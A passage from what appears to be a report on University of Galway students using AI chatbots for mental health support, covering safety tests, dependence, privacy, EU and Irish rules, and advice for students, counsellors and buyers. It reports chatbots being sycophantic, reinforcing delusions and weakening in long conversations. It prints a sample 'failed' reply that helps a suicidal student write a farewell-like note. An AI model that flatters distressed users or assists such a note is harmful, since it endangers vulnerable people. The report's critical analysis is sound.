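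*Expressing stigma and inappropriate responses prevents LLMs from safely replacing mental health providers* (2025) reported that models of the time, including GPT-4o, expressed stigma towards people with some mental health conditions and encouraged delusional thinking, probably because of sycophancy. Newer and larger models did no better than older and smaller ones. An OpenAI update later that year specifically addressed psychosis, and The Decoder reports that acceptable replies rose from 27% to 92% on the company's tests.

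The problem has not disappeared. Rein and colleagues also published 20 long conversations in which testers tried to draw out bad behaviour from a single lightweight model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. Eighteen contained at least one violation, with sycophancy in 15 and reinforcement of psychosis in 10. Because the testers used only one model and were trying to make it fail, the 90% rate does not measure how often ordinary conversations go wrong.

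Sycophancy can also affect students who have no mental illness. *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch et al., 2026) summarises experiments on relationship advice in which AI models were more sycophantic than human advisers. Such advice made people less inclined to act considerately in a conflict, and repeated exposure affected how satisfied they were with their social lives. A student who asks a chatbot about an argument with her sister might come away feeling vindicated and less willing to ring her.

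Reassurance can harm people with anxiety or obsessive-compulsive disorder. Natalia Putrino, a psychologist quoted in The Journal's *Warnings issued against using AI as therapy*, said that they need someone to challenge their patterns of thought. If a student asks a chatbot 20 times whether he locked the door, reassuring him each time may strengthen his urge to ask again.

### A reply that soothes but fails

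*What Users Cannot See* (2026) warns that emotional support from a chatbot can carry subtle risks even when the exchange seems ordinary and helpful. For example, a student might tell a chatbot at 1am that she has stopped going to lectures and that her housemates would be better off without her, then ask for help writing a note to say sorry for everything.

A soothing reply that fails might read: "That sounds exhausting, and your feelings are completely valid. It's thoughtful of you to want to apologise. Here's a warm, honest note you could leave for them."

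A better reply might be: "Before the note, I want to ask about what you said, that they'd be better off without you. Are you thinking about suicide? If you are, could you wake one of your housemates now? You can ring Samaritans on 116 123 or text 50808 at any hour. If you might act on these thoughts, ring 999 or 112. You've told me how guilty you feel, but nothing you've described shows that they want you gone."

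The failed reply treats the student's belief about her housemates as reasonable, never asks what she means, and helps with a note that could be a goodbye. It is still kind, with no insults, lectures or dangerous instructions, and she might well prefer it. The better reply asks her directly what she means, questions the belief without scolding her, and gives her people to contact that night.

The scores in *DistressBench* follow a similar pattern. The median model met 98.2% of the criteria on not moralising and 94.5% on avoiding harmful content, but only 70.3% on suggesting practical sources of help and 46.0% on calming a crisis. The best model reached 74.6% on calming a crisis, so current technology can do much better than the median.

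### Safeguards in long conversations

A chatbot bases each reply on the text of the conversation so far. After 200 messages in a hopeless tone, its original safety instructions are a small part of that text, and a reply that would have looked alarming at the start can seem like a natural continuation. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* acknowledged that ChatGPT's safeguards could break down in long conversations and said the company was strengthening them. The company was also working on how ChatGPT handles danger signs that carry over from one conversation to the next.

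It is hard to say how much of this weakness remains in 2026 models. Rein and colleagues found lower scores in conversations with several turns (68.5%) than in single exchanges (74.2%), but nearly all of those conversations had just three user messages. Some of the gap may also be due to the graders counting only the final reply. A model that gave a helpline number in its first reply and didn't repeat it got no credit for it.

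The Singapore test used conversations of 20 turns, and the long conversations from Scale AI ran to about 40 exchanges. Both found serious failures, but the published results don't show whether the replies got worse as the conversations went on. A direct test would put the same alarming message at turn 2, turn 50 and turn 200 and compare the replies. Until someone publishes such a test for current models, a safe answer to a single question is weak evidence that a chatbot will respond safely late in a long conversation.

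### Growing dependence

A chatbot replies at once, can discuss the same subject any number of times and needs nothing in return. A student who feels relief each time she uses it has a reason to return to it before trying anything harder, such as phoning a friend.

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a joint experiment by OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in which 981 adults used ChatGPT daily for four weeks. Those who spent more time using it ended up lonelier, socialised less with other people, and showed more emotional dependence and problematic use.

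The experiment can't establish that ChatGPT makes people lonely. The researchers randomly assigned people to text or voice and to different kinds of topic, but each person decided how long to talk. The analysis adjusted for how lonely people were at the start, but not for what happened afterwards. Someone whose partner left in the second week might have become lonelier and talked to ChatGPT more as a result.

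The randomized part of the experiment had mixed results. After adjusting for time spent with the chatbot, people assigned to personal topics ended slightly lonelier than those who could talk about anything, but slightly less dependent on the chatbot. Everyone in the study used a chatbot, so it can't show whether using one was better or worse than not using one. Average use was about five minutes a day, and the heaviest user averaged 28, so the results may not apply to the small minority who spend hours with a chatbot.

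Akbulut and colleagues at Google DeepMind ran a five-day trial with 992 people who asked a chatbot for relationship advice. How close people felt to the chatbot depended more on repeated use than on whether it had information about them, so turning off a chatbot's memory may not prevent attachment. *Human-like conversational agents as social partners*, a review of the research, describes dependence and the displacement of other relationships as documented in some groups but not yet measured across whole populations.

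Some students lose interest instead. After the Canadian loneliness trial, students who had talked to the chatbot Sam were less likely to continue than those who had texted another student.

### Delay in seeking care

Relief can make a problem feel less urgent. A student who uses a chatbot for the first six weeks of term before registering for counselling, and then waits two weeks for an appointment, reaches a counsellor in the ninth week. By then she may have missed deadlines that a counsellor could have helped her with.

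The best available evidence is indirect. Dolan reports that students who used Kai became less likely to say they intended to seek traditional therapy. Some may have put off treatment they needed, or they may have felt better and no longer needed it. The trial measured intentions and did not establish whether anyone was harmed by waiting. But Kai had no effect on symptoms of post-traumatic stress, so a student with trauma who used it in place of treatment could delay that treatment by months.

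To separate the two explanations, researchers would have to follow people who still had serious symptoms after using a chatbot and record when they first saw a professional. A counselling service could collect some of this evidence by asking new clients how long they had been struggling and whether they had used a chatbot in that time, but it would learn nothing about students who never registered.

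### Reported deaths and lawsuits

Several families have linked a relative's suicide to a chatbot. Liao and colleagues cite a BBC report that a Character.AI chatbot encouraged a 14-year-old boy in Florida to kill himself, and a lawsuit alleging that Google's Gemini drove a man to suicide. The Australian Psychological Society describes another family's allegation that ChatGPT guided a teenager to take his own life. Allegations in a lawsuit are one side's account until a court has examined them.

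The Journal reported the death of a 29-year-old American woman who had told ChatGPT that she planned to kill herself. The chatbot advised her to get professional help, but it could not alert anyone. Her mother wrote that ChatGPT had not killed her daughter but had catered to her impulse to hide how bad things were. A therapist who knew of her plan could have broken confidentiality to protect her.

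These cases are good evidence that serious failures happen. They can't show how often, and they rarely establish whether the person would have survived if they hadn't used the chatbot. We would also hear about people who decided against suicide after talking to a chatbot only if they chose to tell their story.

### The therapists' warnings and the case against doing nothing

Irish professional bodies have given consistent advice. Wilson quotes Lisa Molloy, chief executive of the Irish Association for Counselling and Psychotherapy, speaking on the radio programme Newstalk Breakfast. Molloy said AI can be useful for information and for pointing people to services, but it misses nuance and can reinforce harmful patterns of thought. CORU, which regulates health professionals in Ireland, strongly advises people to get therapy only from a qualified professional. Maxine Walsh, a psychotherapist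 with Molloy's association, told The Journal that people should "absolutely not" use ChatGPT for mental health advice.

The safety tests support much of this, particularly for people in crisis. But Molloy went too far in saying there was no evidence that AI could replicate the bond between therapist and client. In the Kai trial, students rated their bond with the chatbot about as highly as other students rated theirs with the human group therapists, and those who felt a stronger bond improved more. This is some evidence, although students can feel understood without being understood, and Kai's chief psychologist was one of the researchers who reported the result.

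OpenAI told The Journal that ChatGPT is no substitute for professional care but can offer accessible support. The company said it trains ChatGPT to encourage people in danger to contact professionals or someone they trust. Ireland's Department of Health warned of risks in tools without clinical validation, but said that digital tools can be enough for some people.

The strongest argument for chatbots is that many users would otherwise get no help. Nicholas Jacobson, who led the Therabot research, says in Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* (2025) that nothing replaces in-person care, but that the United States has only one provider for every 1,600 patients with depression or anxiety. On this view, comparing ChatGPT with a good therapist is unfair. The waiting-list trials make a chatbot look better as a treatment than it is, but they come much closer to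 the right comparison for someone who would otherwise go without help.

The argument is good, but it applies less well to Galway than to much of the United States. A student at the university can usually see a counsellor for free within about two weeks. For many, the alternative to a chatbot is to wait for that appointment without help, and a chatbot that eases the wait does good only if the student still goes. For others the alternative is a friend, and the Canadian trial suggests that even a stranger would relieve their loneliness more than a chatbot would.

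Jacobson's team also warns that generative AI can become dangerous to people in crisis if clinicians don't oversee it, so the shortage of therapists is a better argument for a supervised therapy chatbot than for ChatGPT. The trial by Kuta and colleagues gives some reason to expect a small benefit from ChatGPT for a mildly distressed student who would otherwise lie awake, and little reason to fear harm. No trial described here shows that a general-purpose chatbot benefits students with suicidal thoughts or signs of psychosis, and the safety tests show failures that could be fatal.

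## What students, counsellors and universities can do

Most of the useful steps cost little and make sense whether 25% or 60% of Galway's students use AI for mental health support. The exact share matters mainly for decisions about spending.

### Planning for 5,000 students or 12,000

Applying the Bath result of 25% to Galway's 20,000 students gives 5,000 people, and taking the headline figure of 60% at face value gives 12,000. Neither figure is a measure of how many students are in trouble. Waterman reported that 8.6% of Bath students treat AI as a therapist or coach, and the same share at Galway would be about 1,720 people. If this group made up the same proportion of Galway's 60% as it does of Bath's 25%, it would be about 4,100. HEPI's *When students turn to AI for wellbeing support* (2026) cites a UK survey in which around 15% of students used AI for companionship, advice or loneliness,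 which would be about 3,000 students at Galway.

The number of extra counsellors needed depends on which estimate of users is right. If a campaign encouraged students who confide in chatbots to see a counsellor, and 5% of all users registered as a result, the service would gain 250 new clients on the lower estimate or 600 on the higher. At four sessions each, they would need 1,000 or 2,400 sessions. A counsellor who holds 20 sessions a week for 30 weeks provides 600, so the service would need two or four more counsellors.

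The price of a therapy chatbot may also depend on the number of users, but the survey is a poor way to estimate that number because students who like ChatGPT may not switch to a chatbot the university picked. A small pilot would show how many do.

Other decisions are the same whether the figure is 25% or 60%. A page of guidance takes as much work to write for 5,000 readers as for 12,000. A counsellor with 20 clients should expect about five AI users at 25% and twelve at 60%, but has to ask all 20 in either case to find out who they are. The figure also doesn't affect which safety tests a chatbot should pass or which laws it must comply with. The university can therefore publish guidance and train staff now, and wait for a better survey before it creates permanent posts or buys a licence for everyone.

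### A procedure for students

A student who is going to use a general-purpose chatbot anyway can lower the risk.

1. Choose a task where somebody will catch a mistake. The clinical psychologist Patapia Tzotzoli, in *Can AI chatbots help support your mental health?*, suggests asking for journal prompts, ideas for a daily routine or questions to take to a GP. A bad routine wastes a morning, and a GP will correct a misguided question. Diagnosis is riskier, because chatbots currently overdiagnose mental health conditions, as the University of Edinburgh warns its students. A chatbot can still help put symptoms in order for a professional to read. It should never decide whether someone starts, stops or changes medication.
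2. Leave out whatever identifies a person, including names, student numbers, addresses, medical letters and screenshots of other people's messages. "My housemate" works as well as her name. This limits the damage if a conversation leaks, but it doesn't make the student anonymous, because the account usually has an email address attached. Before the first conversation, check whether the settings let you turn off memory and the use of your messages for training.
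3. Ask for the other side. Tzotzoli recommends telling the chatbot to play devil's advocate, since it tends to agree. That suits a belief like "my sister ignored me on purpose". It is a bad idea for "my friends would miss me", because a persuasive case against that could hurt someone who is already low.
4. Decide beforehand when to finish and what to do next, such as 15 minutes and then a text to a friend or an email to the counselling service. Start a new conversation for a new problem, since safeguards can weaken in very long ones.
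5. Stop and contact a person at once if you are thinking about suicide or self-harm, feel unsafe, or see or hear things that other people don't. A chatbot may miss the danger, and it cannot come to the door.

Some signs of trouble build up slowly. A student might ask a chatbot for the same reassurance every night, lose sleep to the conversations, cancel plans with friends, or keep putting off an appointment because the chatbot has made them feel a little better. Any of these is a good reason to register for counselling, even if the conversations feel helpful.

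These contacts work in Ireland:

- in immediate danger, ring 999 or 112
- text HELLO to 50808, or WhatsApp 086 180 0280, to reach Text About It, which is free at any hour according to spunout's *250,000 Conversations* (2026)
- ring Samaritans on 116 123, also at any hour
- tell the university's counselling service that you are in crisis, and it will see you the same day during opening hours

Saving the numbers in advance is worthwhile because Tzotzoli's article, like much advice in English, lists British services such as the text line 85258, and a chatbot could give an Irish student the same number.

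Young people who wait for a chatbot to suggest a helpline may wait too long. The youth charity spunout reported that AI chatbots were referring more young people to its messaging service, and that these young people were "at a higher rate of distress" and took longer to calm, according to Casey (2026), in *Helpline spunout.ie reports rise in AI chatbot referrals of young people*. The rise is partly good news, because it means chatbots do send people to humans. The greater distress could mean that young people spend too long with the chatbot first, or only that chatbots mention helplines when someone is already very upset.

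### The privacy gap

A Galway counsellor keeps what a student says confidential, with narrow exceptions, whereas a chatbot company has to protect it only as far as its terms and data protection law require. Tzotzoli notes that the company may store conversations, review them and use them to improve its system. The Mental Health Foundation's *What is the role of AI in supporting good mental health?* mentions companies that have released conversations publicly.

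A student worried about a housemate with an eating disorder might describe the problem to a chatbot and include the housemate's name. A company then holds health information about someone who never agreed to that and doesn't know. A counsellor who heard the same thing would have a professional duty to keep it private.

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law, does apply to these companies. *When mental health apps make false claims and cause unintended harm*, an older Irish Examiner article, tells readers they can assume that an app's developer must comply if the app has prices in euros. Article 9 puts health data in a special category. To use such data, an organisation needs both an ordinary legal basis and one of the listed exceptions. One exception covers care by people with a duty of professional secrecy, which suits a counselling service. A company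 that sells a general-purpose chatbot would more likely need the user's explicit consent.

The GDPR also lets students ask a company for a copy of their data, ask it to delete that data, and complain to Ireland's Data Protection Commission. These rights protect students, but less than a counsellor's confidentiality does, because a company with a valid legal basis can let its staff read a conversation or train a model on it.

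The comparison favours some chatbots on at least one point. They let users delete a conversation, while the counselling service keeps its records for seven years.

### A procedure for counsellors

Counsellors have had little help with this so far. *The AI guidance gap is a mental health problem* (Spacey, 2026) reports on a survey of 128 members of Britain's University Mental Health Advisers Network. On students and AI, they most often mentioned its use as a counsellor or therapist. One adviser knew of a student who used AI as a form of self-harm, and felt that the profession was not "ahead of this". The network has about 800 members, and those with strong views may have been more likely to answer.

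It is best to ask all new clients about AI use at their first assessment. Counsellors who ask only students who seem isolated or are on computing courses will miss many users and make those they do ask feel singled out. Shame can also stop students from telling a counsellor. Wonkhe found that students' written answers in the Cibyl study were full of apology, with openings such as "it's embarrassing to admit".

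A question about chatbots can go with the others about support. One possible wording, which nobody has tested, is "When things get bad, people talk to friends, family, a helpline, or something like ChatGPT. Which of those have you tried?" Listing the chatbot among ordinary choices lets a student say yes without feeling that they are confessing, whereas a leading question such as "You're not using ChatGPT for this, are you?" invites them to say no.

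Some students will connect any question about AI with cheating. In Spacey's survey, 38% of the advisers had supported students whom a university had sanctioned over AI in the previous academic year. A counsellor should say early that the question has nothing to do with coursework and that the service's usual confidentiality rules apply to the answer.

If the student says yes, three more questions are usually enough to decide what to do next: what do you use it for, what does it do that people don't, and has it ever told you something that worried you?

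| What the student describes | What the counsellor can do |
|---|---|
| Looking things up, planning, rehearsing a conversation | Leave it alone, correct any errors, and perhaps use the rehearsal in the session |
| Nightly talks because nobody else is around | Work on the loneliness, and agree on a person or service for that hour before suggesting less use |
| Asking for the same reassurance repeatedly | Treat it as reassurance-seeking, as with a parent or partner who always answers |
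| Believing something strange that the chatbot supports | Assess for psychosis, and consider a referral to a doctor |
| Telling the chatbot about suicidal thoughts | Ask directly about suicide now, find out what the chatbot answered, and make a safety plan |

Telling a student to stop using a chatbot immediately is rarely a good first step, because it may be the only support she has at 3am. The exceptions are when the chatbot is reinforcing a delusion or giving dangerous information. The counsellor should then tell her plainly that it is making things worse.

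Some students will offer to show their counsellor a conversation with a chatbot. Reading a few lines together can reveal more than a summary, particularly if the student has told the chatbot something she can't say aloud. The counsellor shouldn't demand to see the conversation, or copy a whole transcript into notes that the service keeps for years. Counsellors also shouldn't paste a client's words into a general-purpose chatbot to get ideas, because that would send the client's health data to the company that runs it.

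The approach is going wrong if students stop mentioning AI after the first session, if sessions turn into arguments about technology, or if a student checks everything the counsellor says with ChatGPT and reports back each week on what it said. In the last case, the counsellor could ask what the student hopes the chatbot will say. Students can also bring up their AI use themselves, as Syracuse University's *Safer Use of AI in Mental Health* recommends.

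### Discouraging use, publishing guidance or buying a chatbot

Health bodies, charities and universities agree that a chatbot should not replace professional care or handle a crisis, but they disagree about what else to tell people. England's health service urged young people to stop using chatbots as a substitute for therapy (Watling, 2025, *NHS urges young people not to use ‘harmful’ AI chatbots as therapist*). Syracuse University advises against using AI for emotional support at all. The Mental Health Foundation instead advises people who already use it, and suggests platforms built for mental health. Rethink Mental Illness' *Mental health and AI chatbots* also distinguishes general-purpose chatbots from those designed for therapy, and urges caution with the general-purpose ones. Jeffrey Lambert, who led the Bath study, told the University of Bath that ignoring the practice is the wrong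 response, because students are already using AI "whether or not universities and healthcare services are ready for it".

The best argument for discouraging students from using AI this way comes from research for the charity Mind. One in five people had used a chatbot for their mental health in the past year, and three in five of those had done so in place of more formal support, according to the Patient Information Forum's *Mind publishes new resources on impact of AI on mental health*. The published figures don't separate people who might otherwise have seen a therapist from those who might have done nothing. In the Cibyl study, many students wrote that they used AI alongside other support.

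Advice against using AI for emotional support is also hard to word clearly. Syracuse advises against such use but accepts "general guidance one might typically seek from a friend", and a heartbroken student's question could reasonably count as either. Vague rules also have side effects. Spacey describes disabled students who stopped using state-funded software because they feared it broke their university's rules on AI. A warning about chatbots and mental health could similarly make a student afraid to tell a counsellor that she uses one.

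Guidance is therefore the better first step for Galway. One page could cover the lower-risk uses, what to leave out of prompts, when to stop using AI, and the Irish contacts. Students and counsellors should help write it. Spacey reports that the people who wrote the University of Limerick's policy on AI and academic integrity later said they should have invited more student representatives and disability staff. Before the page is published, the students' union could time ten students as they look for the crisis number on it.

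The university also needs to tell lecturers about it. Wonkhe reports that the share of students who have talked to academic staff about their mental health rose from 10% to 16% after 2021, though the mix of respondents has changed. Lecturers should have a named contact to whom they can refer a worried student. One respondent had tried twice to book counselling, found no space, and received only links to a web page. Guidance that refers students to a full service would leave more of them without help, so the counselling service should see the draft and say how many extra students it can take.

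Guidance is failing if nobody can find it, if its phone numbers are out of date, or if students quote it as permission to use a chatbot in place of care. The psychotherapist Maxine Walsh told The Journal that the way to stop people using AI as therapy is to employ more public psychotherapists and extend insurance cover. The university can't do that nationally, but it should compare the cost of more counselling with the cost of any chatbot it considers.

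### The rules in Ireland in December 2026

A chatbot is a medical device only if its maker intends it for a medical purpose, so a student asking ChatGPT about panic attacks doesn't make it one. Software intended for diagnosis or therapy falls into at least class IIa under EU rules, according to the International Bar Association's *Digital therapeutics and AI-driven health apps*, and an independent body must assess it before it goes on sale. The HSE, Ireland's public health service, explains that such software must carry the CE mark in Ireland, where the Health Products Regulatory Authority (HPRA) supervises the market. The HPRA has treated standalone software as covered by these rules, according to Matheson's *App stores may be subject to EU medical device regulatory frameworks*.

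A product may fall outside the rules if its maker describes it as being for "wellbeing". In Britain, which has its own law, a tool needs regulation as a device if it has both a medical purpose and complex functions, according to *Digital mental health technology qualification and classification*. A company could call its chatbot a companion in the contract but tell the university in a sales meeting that it treats depression. The university should ask for the intended purpose in writing and compare it with the advertising.

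The EU's AI Act adds duties that depend on an organisation's role. A provider develops an AI system, or has one developed, and offers it under its own name, while a deployer uses a system under its own authority. A university that licenses a chatbot would normally be a deployer, but one that commissions its own could be a provider. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, took effect on 27 July 2026 and postponed some of these duties. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules* sets out the dates.

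| Rule | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| GDPR, including health data | In force |
| Medical device rules | In force |
| AI Act: ban on inferring emotions from biometric data in education | In force since 2 February 2025 |
| AI Act: staff knowledge of AI ("AI literacy") | In force since 2 February 2025, reworded in July 2026 |
| AI Act: telling people that they are talking to AI | In force since 2 August 2026 |
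| AI Act: high-risk duties for listed uses, such as in education | Delayed to 2 December 2027 |
| AI Act: high-risk duties for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | Delayed to 2 August 2028 |

The AI Act's list of high-risk uses in education covers matters such as admissions and exams, so a therapy chatbot would more likely count as high-risk because it is a medical device. Its maker would then have until August 2028 to meet the Act's high-risk duties, but must already meet the medical device rules.

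The disclosure duty falls on providers. The European Commission's non-binding *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) advise that one clear notice at the start is usually enough, but that repeated reminders are likely to be necessary where users may be in distress, seek health advice or grow attached. A notice hidden in the terms and conditions is not enough, nor is a vague word such as "assistant". This matters for Cara if the university counts as its provider. The duty changes little for a student who already knows that ChatGPT is an AI.

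The EU AI Act's ban on inferring emotions could surprise a buyer. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under EU AI Act* explains that the ban covers emotions inferred from biometric data, such as a voice or face, but not from written text. A typed chatbot is therefore not covered, but a voice version that judges a student's mood from her tone may be. The exception for therapy applies only to CE-marked medical devices and doesn't include general monitoring for stress or burnout.

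According to Cooley, the duty on AI literacy has shifted towards the European Commission and national governments. The EU text still requires providers and deployers to take measures to support their staff's understanding of AI, though they need not guarantee any particular level. If Galway licenses a chatbot, training the counsellors who work with it would be a sensible way to comply.

The Department of Enterprise's *Regulation of Artificial Intelligence Act 2026 (Commencement) Order 2026* (2026) brought all but two minor paragraphs of Ireland's own Regulation of Artificial Intelligence Act into operation on 31 July 2026. The Act set up the AI Office of Ireland, the public's point of contact for the AI Act, according to McCann FitzGerald's *AI Act Round-Up*. A stricter law is possible. The HSE's *Question from Deputy Liam Quaide* (2026) records that a member of the Dáil asked the Minister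 for Health in April 2026 about plans to ban AI "therapy".

### Evaluating a therapy chatbot

If Galway does buy one, its endorsement would lead more students to use the product, even if it is a poor one. According to the university's own research, young people are more likely to use digital tools that trusted organisations recommend. In July 2026, HIQA, Ireland's health standards body, published national guidance for health and social care services, under which any new technology must be safe and trustworthy before use. The counselling service would benefit from applying this guidance.

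Before signing anything, the university should:

1. Obtain the intended purpose, the device class and the CE certificate, and check that they cover the version on offer.
2. Read the trials and see whom they left out. Orygen's *How effective is artificial intelligence (AI) in youth mental health interventions?* reviewed 13 chatbots and found that many studies excluded young people with a diagnosis, severe symptoms or current treatment. A good result from such a study says little about the students a counselling service worries about most.
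3. Have counsellors write 50 or so messages, including indirect signs of suicidal thinking, and send each one early and late in a conversation. The replies must give Irish contacts and cope with a student who says she's "grand" when she clearly isn't.
4. Settle the data terms. The contract should forbid training on students' conversations, set a deletion date, and state who can read what. The university should also carry out the impact assessment that the GDPR requires for high-risk uses of data.
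5. Name the person who will respond when the system flags a student at 3am. If nobody will, the university should say so to students on the first screen.

The charity Mental Health UK adds that people with experience of mental illness should shape the design and testing, and that companies should take full part in any review of harm.

The next step should be a pilot with a fair comparison. The university could randomly assign volunteers to the chatbot or a good self-help workbook, and send anyone with severe symptoms in either group to a counsellor. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.3 standard deviations in depression, it would need about 175 students in each group at the end. If 35% dropped out, as happened in the Kai trial, it would have to recruit about 540 in total. That is a lot for one university, so Galway might run the pilot jointly with others.

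Besides symptoms, the pilot should record how many students who needed a counsellor reached one, and how long that took. Even if 1,000 students used the chatbot without a serious incident, the true rate of such incidents could be as high as 0.3%, or 15 people among 5,000 users. The university should therefore keep monitoring the chatbot after adopting it, give students an easy way to report bad replies, and have a counsellor read the reports every week.

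The university should write down in advance what would make it switch the chatbot off, such as a single failure to offer human help after a clear disclosure of suicidal intent. It should resend the 50 test messages whenever the company changes the underlying model, because the earlier results came from a different product. Heavy use alone is not a sign of success. The university should reconsider renewing if use climbs while fewer distressed students register for counselling, or if managers start citing the chatbot as a reason not to replace a counsellor who leaves. In the Cibyl study, 60% of respondents preferred counselling in person and 19% preferred it online. A counsellor who holds 600 sessions a year could see 150 students for four sessions each.
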